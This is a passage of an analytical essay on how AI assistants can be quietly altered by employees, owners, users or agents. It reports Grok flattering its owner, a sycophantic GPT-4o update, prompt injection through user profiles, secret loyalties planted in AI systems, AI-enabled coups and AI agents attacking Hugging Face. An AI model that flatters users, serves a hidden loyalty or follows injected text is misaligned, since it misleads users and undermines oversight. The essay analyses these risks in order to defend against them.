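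He also said that the manipulation had happened "earlier today", but users had been reporting the praise for about a week. He had blamed users in July too, two days before xAI announced a fault in its own instructions. His explanation probably accounts for some of the replies but not the general pattern.

Nobody has shown that anyone at xAI changed anything to make Grok flatter Musk, although The Daily Beast claims in its headline that he did it himself. The flattery could have come from a new instruction, a side effect of training, or the same tendency to defer to its owner that Grok 4 had shown in July. Musk blamed trick questions, which xAI could have tested by asking Grok the same plain questions about him and another billionaire. If Grok praised only Musk, trick questions weren't the cause.

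### Similar replies with other causes

#### OpenAI's flattering update

OpenAI also had a problem with flattery that spring, caused by an update the company had approved. It released the update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, encouraged their doubts and anger, and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April, according to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

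OpenAI first trains such a model on examples of ideal responses (Willison, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025). It then uses reinforcement learning, which makes the model more likely to give replies that score well. This time, OpenAI gave too much weight to users clicking "thumbs up" (The Decoder, *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone*, 2025). People tend to approve of replies that agree with them, so the model learned to agree.

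Requiring a second person's approval wouldn't have prevented the flattery, because OpenAI had already approved the update that caused it. Publishing the system prompt wouldn't have revealed the problem either, since the flattery came from the model itself. If something similar happened at xAI in November, no individual employee would be to blame.

#### Text from users' profiles

In August 2026 Grok generated a false accusation that Musk had viewed child sexual abuse material and a call for his assassination. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026) reports that users had got it to repeat inflammatory text from their profiles. Grok's own explanation was a "prompt-injection glitch". Prompt injection means hiding instructions in material that a model reads, so that it follows them as if they came from its operator or user. Grok's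 explanation is weak evidence on its own, but the article also says that users manipulated it, and Musk is very unlikely to have ordered such a message.

Researchers had warned xAI about this kind of weakness long before. In December 2024 Willison wrote about the findings of Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, who had noticed that Grok's system prompt began with the user's name, handle and location, so an attacker could make Grok behave differently for a particular person or place. xAI had closed his reports as "informational". The August 2026 users may have found another route, but in both cases Grok read text that strangers had written and could treat it as instructions.

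Grok's replies in May 2025 and August 2026 would have looked much alike to readers on X, with Grok saying something outrageous that nobody in the thread had asked about. xAI blamed someone inside the company for the May 2025 replies, while the text in August 2026 came from users. Readers can't tell the source from the reply, but xAI could compare the instructions its system sent to the model before and after the change, if it keeps them.

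### xAI's promises after May 2025

After the "white genocide" replies, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, stop employees from changing them without review, and have a team watch for bad replies around the clock. It published the prompts incompletely and only for a while, and outsiders can't check whether it kept the other two promises.

Anthropic, a rival developer, had published the system prompts for its Claude apps since August 2024, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), so Neowin was wrong to call xAI the first leading AI company to publish such prompts. The institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found in November 2025 that xAI was regularly releasing its prompts and that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published none for their leading models.

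But xAI had left the lines it blamed in July out of the prompts it published on GitHub. Willison thought the company was copying its prompts there by hand, and recommended that it publish them automatically whenever it deployed a new version. Automatic publication would also have exposed an employee's unreviewed edit, if the edit went through the same system.

The updates then seem to have stopped. A copy of SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a page that tracks the collection, showed at the end of May 2026 that xAI had last updated the collection six months earlier. In April 2026 Willison (2026) called Anthropic the only major AI lab that published the system prompts of its chat products. xAI may not have changed its prompts during those six months, but that would be surprising, since it had changed them several times in one month the year before. In July 2026 it did publish the prompts and code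 for its coding tool.

The evidence on the other two promises is weak. xAI did not blame an employee for either of the later 2025 cases, so its review process may have improved. The monitoring team, if xAI had set it up by July, did not stop the antisemitic replies for most of a day.

xAI has also been slow to announce changes to another product. Grokipedia, its machine-written encyclopedia, stopped reviewing suggested edits in April 2026 without telling anyone, according to DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*. They published their findings in August.

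## How far the platform cases apply to AI assistants

The platform cases suggest four conclusions about AI assistants:

1. More people can change an assistant than its developer believes.
2. Changes come to light through their visible effects more than through logs.
3. Owners meet fewer checks than employees.
4. A developer can reverse a change quickly once it knows about it.

All four rest on cases that somebody noticed and made public, which weakens some of them much more than others.

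### What the known cases leave out

Suppose that staff and owners secretly make 20 changes to AI assistants over several years (all the numbers are invented). Ten are obvious, like the one that led Grok to bring up "white genocide" when people asked about baseball. The other ten are quiet, like an instruction to skip certain sources on one subject. If the public has a 90% chance of finding out about each obvious change and a 10% chance for each quiet one, the public record will contain about nine obvious changes and one quiet one. Anyone reading that record would conclude that 90% of changes are obvious, when only half are.

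Dividing each count by its probability of detection corrects for missed cases, giving 9 / 0.9 = 10 obvious changes and 1 / 0.1 = 10 quiet ones. But nobody knows the real probability for quiet changes. If it were 0.01, one known case would suggest about a hundred quiet changes. Chance also affects the count. Even at 0.1, there is a 35% chance that none of the ten quiet changes is ever detected.

The same problem affects conclusions about who makes the changes. An owner can order skilled engineers to help, so owners' changes may tend to be quieter. Suppose that employees made eight of the obvious changes and two of the quiet ones, and that owners made the rest:

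| Who made the change | Obvious | Quiet | Total made | Expected to become public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 8 | 2 | 10 | 7.4 |
| Owners | 2 | 8 | 10 | 2.6 |

Even if employees and owners made equally many changes, the record could attribute nearly three times as many to employees. It could also be skewed the other way, since journalists watch famous owners closely and an owner's order usually has more witnesses. The number of known cases is therefore very weak evidence of which group is the greater danger.

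Known changes probably also last less time than undiscovered ones. A developer has to learn of a change to end it early, and an instruction that nobody notices may stay in place for years.

Selection bias is less of a problem for claims about what is possible. If xAI's account is true, one of its employees changed Grok's instructions without asking anyone, which shows that this can happen even if many other cases are missing. Counts from inspecting a company are also more reliable than counts of scandals. New York's regulator found that more than 1,000 people at Twitter had access to its internal tools, whether or not they had misused them. However, it investigated Twitter because hackers had got in, so its figure may not be typical of companies with better security.

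### Who can change an assistant

The main evidence that a company's assurances about access can be unreliable comes from Twitter, whose assurances conflicted with the New York regulator's findings and the GodMode complaint. At xAI, one new employee was able to change the answers that every Grok user received in February 2025, and someone bypassed the review process that May.

The best objection is that these cases show that companies made misleading statements, not that they believed them. Twitter's employees had complained about loose access for years, so its managers may have known how many people had it. An assistant also needs far fewer people with access. A platform with hundreds of millions of accounts needs a large support staff who can alter them, whereas a dozen people could maintain a system prompt.

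But a developer that counts only those dozen people will miss the engineers who maintain the surrounding software and the people who choose training examples. xAI blamed its July 2025 failure on a code update rather than an edit to its published prompts.

I therefore expect a weaker version of the conclusion to hold for assistants. Developers may know who can edit the system prompt, but they are less likely to know everyone who can change an assistant's answers.

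### How a change comes to light

Most of the known changes were discovered because people noticed something odd. Visitors found Trump's page missing, members of The_Donald spotted altered comments, and X users found their feeds full of Musk's posts. Twitter's logs were reportedly too poor to show who had done what.

However, a company that catches an employee through its logs has little reason to announce it. A former Twitter employee said the company had caught people deleting accounts on their last day at work and kept the cases quiet. The public learned only from the press about TikTok's record of staff promoting their own accounts and Meta's discipline of workers who took over accounts. Companies may catch many more cases through logs than the public record suggests.

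Relying on visible effects is even riskier for assistants, because conversations with them are mostly private. Everyone who visited Trump's page saw the same error message and could confirm it with other people. Feeds differ from reader to reader, but posts have public view counts, and thousands of users can compare what they see. Grok is unusual among assistants because it replies in public threads, where a reporter could compare its answers and see the pattern. If the same instruction had been given to an assistant that people use privately, each user would have seen one strange reply and might have blamed an ordinary malfunction.

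An assistant's answers also vary when nobody has changed anything. If an assistant criticises a tax plan in 50% of its answers and a new instruction raises this to 60%, a tester would need nearly 400 answers from each version to detect the difference reliably (allowing a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 20% risk of missing a real change). A user who asks only twice could not reliably detect it. The tester would also have to collect the first 400 answers before the change, or have a copy of the old instructions to run again, as the New York Times did with Grok.

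A developer that stores every version of its system prompt can find a newly added line in seconds. Good records therefore matter more for assistants than they did in most of the platform cases.

### Checks on owners

Twitter's engineers boosted Musk's posts on his orders, and Reddit's Steve Huffman kept his job after secretly rewriting users' comments. Both companies would probably have been less generous to a junior employee who made such changes on their own initiative.

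The best counterexample is that Twitter's security staff refused to give an outside writer the unlimited access Musk had ordered. There may be many others, because the public has nothing to discover when staff talk an owner out of an order. Owners also attract attention that employees do not. For example, French prosecutors want judges to place Musk himself under formal investigation.

These checks matter, but most take effect only after a change has been made. Software can block a change that an employee tries to make without approval, while prosecutors may take years to act against an owner who has already made one.

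The early checks are probably weaker for AI assistants. Twitter's security staff could cite a federal order that protected users' private information, but an instruction to slant an assistant's answer need not expose such information. Boosting Musk's posts involved dozens of people who could talk to a journalist, while one person, possibly the owner, can add a sentence to a system prompt.

Training a behaviour into a model normally takes more people than writing it into the prompt. An owner who wants a slant that doesn't show in the prompt may therefore have to let more employees know about it, at least while people still do most of the training work.

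### Undoing a change

Twitter restored Trump's account in eleven minutes, and xAI says it withdrew its February 2025 instruction as soon as users pointed it out. Even trained behaviour can sometimes be removed quickly. OpenAI was able to begin withdrawing its flattering version of GPT-4o after three days because it had an earlier version to restore.

Restoring an earlier version works only if the developer knows which version doesn't contain the change. A system prompt is ordinary text, and anyone with access can read it and delete a line. A model stores what it has learned in billions of numbers, which aren't labelled with the behaviour they produce, so testers have to infer a behaviour such as praising the owner from the model's answers. If the behaviour appears only on certain subjects, they may never ask a question that triggers it.

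Developers also can't be sure of removing an unwanted behavior from a model. They can train the model further, but it may learn to behave well only on questions like the ones used in that training. If they have already trained a newer model on its answers, the newer model may have picked up the same behavior.

Restoring the system doesn't necessarily restore its users' opinions either. The best evidence comes from *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), the seven-week experiment in *Nature*. The researchers paid active X users in the United States to stay on either the algorithmic feed or the chronological one, which shows posts from followed accounts by time posted. The final sample was 4,965 users.

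Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one made people 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. It did not measurably change which party they supported or how they felt about the other party.

Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect in the opposite direction. The researchers think this is because the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and people kept following them after it was switched off. So a platform could remove a biased ranking rule and still leave much of its influence in place.

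The result has limits. Only about 1,200 participants had started on the chronological feed, and they had chosen it, so they may react to an algorithm differently from other people. The study relied on self-reports of compliance for most participants. The researchers also acknowledged that a platform can change its algorithm during a study without their knowledge.

### Whether people notice

Participants in the *Nature* experiment knew which feed they were using. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues tested something closer to a secret change in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), a study that *Science* published in 2025. During the 2024 US election campaign, 1,256 X users installed a browser extension that could reorder their feeds. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for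 undemocratic practices. For a week, the extension pushed these posts down some people's feeds and added more of them to others'.

People who saw fewer such posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the opposing party on a 100-degree scale, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers compare each shift to about three years of change in American attitudes, but both estimates are uncertain enough that the true effects could be close to zero.

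About 74% of participants said they had not noticed the extension affecting their experience, but this figure includes the control groups, whose feeds the extension did not reorder. Stronger evidence that people missed the reordering is that the remaining participants guessed at changes the researchers hadn't made. Participants had installed experimental software and had reason to be suspicious, so ordinary users would probably be less likely to notice. The sample was limited to Democrats and Republicans who used X on a computer and saw at least some politics there, and the researchers took no measurements later than the day after the experiment.

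#### Biased chatbots

Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, altered a chatbot much as someone would by editing its system prompt. They added hidden instructions to each message so that GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model now several generations old, would lean liberal, lean conservative or stay neutral. The 299 participants, split almost evenly between Democrats and Republicans, used it to learn about obscure political topics and to divide a city's budget among four services.

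Participants' budgets moved towards the chatbot's politics. Democrats who used the conservative version cut education by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' services by 5.5. Republicans who used the liberal version cut public safety by 6.6 points and raised education by 5.0. The biased versions also often moved opinions on the obscure topics, even against a participant's own party. But the liberal version didn't increase support for liberal causes more than the neutral one did, apparently because the neutral one had already moved people that way.

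The biased versions emphasised different things from the neutral one, such as safety or equality, but their persuasion techniques were not noticeably different. A user looking for pushy language would therefore have found nothing unusual.

About 54% of the people who used a biased version recognised that it was biased, but it seems to have influenced them as much as those who didn't. This is worrying, but the evidence is weak. Fewer than 200 people used a biased version, which may be too few to reveal a difference, and people who spot bias may differ from those who don't in other ways. Some may have guessed, so 54% may overstate how many noticed the bias. The study measured only immediate effects.

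Writing assistants may be harder to resist because they offer words that users can adopt as their own. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two experiments, with 2,582 participants, in which an assistant suggested biased sentence completions on social questions. Participants' attitudes moved towards the position the suggestions favoured, and most participants were unaware of the bias or its influence.

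*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers a plausible reason. Participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but they were choosing from those a biased assistant showed them. The researchers caution that their work is not strictly causal. If this explanation is right, a user can check every suggestion honestly and still end up with a slanted essay. Grok's February 2025 instruction to ignore certain sources would have worked in a similar way.

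Users who learn about a distortion may keep using the product anyway. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 2,939 people wrote political paragraphs with and without AI. The AI distorted how the writers came across, for example by making them seem more opinionated. The writers objected to many of these distortions but still preferred the AI's text after the researchers pointed them out. When the researchers used the data to reduce the distortions, users accepted the text less often. A developer choosing between the two versions by user approval would therefore have kept the more distorting one.

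#### Whether warnings help

Warnings have had mixed results. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans, some of whom were told that developers or others can instruct chatbots to persuade people and present information selectively. This warning cut the chatbot's effect on political attitudes by about half and did not significantly reduce trust in AI generally.

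Telling people which side the chatbot would argue for added no clear benefit. This is encouraging for dealing with unannounced changes, because a company could show the general warning without knowing that anyone had tampered with its assistant. However, the study has not yet been peer reviewed, and in the second experiment alone the general warning's effect narrowly missed statistical significance.

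DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) found a smaller effect in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*. They asked ChatGPT to talk 2,144 Americans out of economic beliefs that most academic economists reject. Telling people beforehand that ChatGPT was biased against their party reduced its persuasive effect by 28%. ChatGPT had instructions to stay truthful, so the warning made arguments that were probably sound less persuasive. Public accusations that an assistant is rigged could have the same effect, whether or not they are true.

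The experiments with writing assistants found no such protection. Scientific American quotes Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, as saying that they had warned people before and after, and "nothing helped". This may be because people who have been warned can argue with a chatbot, whereas accepting half a sentence from a writing assistant involves no argument. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's transcripts, people who saw the strongest warning wrote more and argued more.

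None of these experiments reproduces a quiet change to a popular assistant. The researchers usually gave their chatbots a strong slant, so the results probably overstate the effect of a subtle one. But participants had only a few exchanges with a chatbot, while real users may consult the same assistant every day for years.

### Lone employees or company leaders

Security specialists often worry most about the lone employee, as Zatko did at Twitter after the attack on the Capitol. One reason is that a company has one chief executive but may have 1,000 people with access. If each has a 0.1% chance of misusing that access in a given year, the company should expect about one case a year. Any of them might have a grudge or need money, and a foreign government needs to recruit only one of them.

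In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) worry more about the people in charge. They consider future AI systems that surpass the best human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. Forethought's summary of the report, *AI-enabled coups*, names the leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to use such systems to seize power.

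They argue that even dictators currently depend on other people, since soldiers can refuse to shoot and civil servants can refuse to carry out orders. If AI systems could do that work and were loyal to one leader, the leader would no longer need those people's consent. Two other worries they raise are secret loyalties, where a system seems to serve everyone but covertly serves one person or group, and a few people having exclusive access to the most dangerous capabilities.

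The platform cases support this argument's point about dependence on staff, since Twitter's employees limited one of Musk's orders and exposed another. If AI agents had written the code that boosted his posts, there might have been nobody to object or to tell a journalist.

The platform cases provide almost no evidence about whether anyone could use AI to take over a country. Staging a coup is a far bigger step than promoting one's own tweets, and a leader who tried it would face courts, armies and rival companies that have no equivalent in a dispute over a feed. A coup would also depend on capabilities and loyalties that cannot be judged from these cases. Someone can accept that owners face too few checks at X and still think a coup very unlikely.

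The two camps disagree less about remedies than about who should control them. An employee or a chief executive could plant a secret loyalty in an AI system, and the same audit might find it in either case. But if the auditors report only to the chief executive, the audit protects the company only from its employees. Davidson and colleagues recommend enforced rules against misuse, audits for secret loyalties and shared access to the most advanced systems. They also want governments to buy AI for critical uses from several independent suppliers, so that no single company's leader controls all of it.

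Lone employees may well cause more incidents than leaders do, although the public record is too selective to prove it. But companies already have good reasons to stop rogue employees, who embarrass both the company and its owner. Companies have much less reason to restrain the owner, so regulators and outside auditors should concentrate on leaders.

An investigator can no longer assume that an employee or leader made an unexplained change, because it could have been an AI agent, which carries out tasks in many steps with little supervision. In July 2026, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI concluded in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) that the agents were probably its own. Those agents did not rewrite an assistant's instructions, but an agent with permission to edit code could. If it worked through an employee's account, the log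 would show the employee's name, as with a stolen login. To tell whether the employee or the agent was responsible, the company would need to record which commands came from an agent and what its user had asked it to do.
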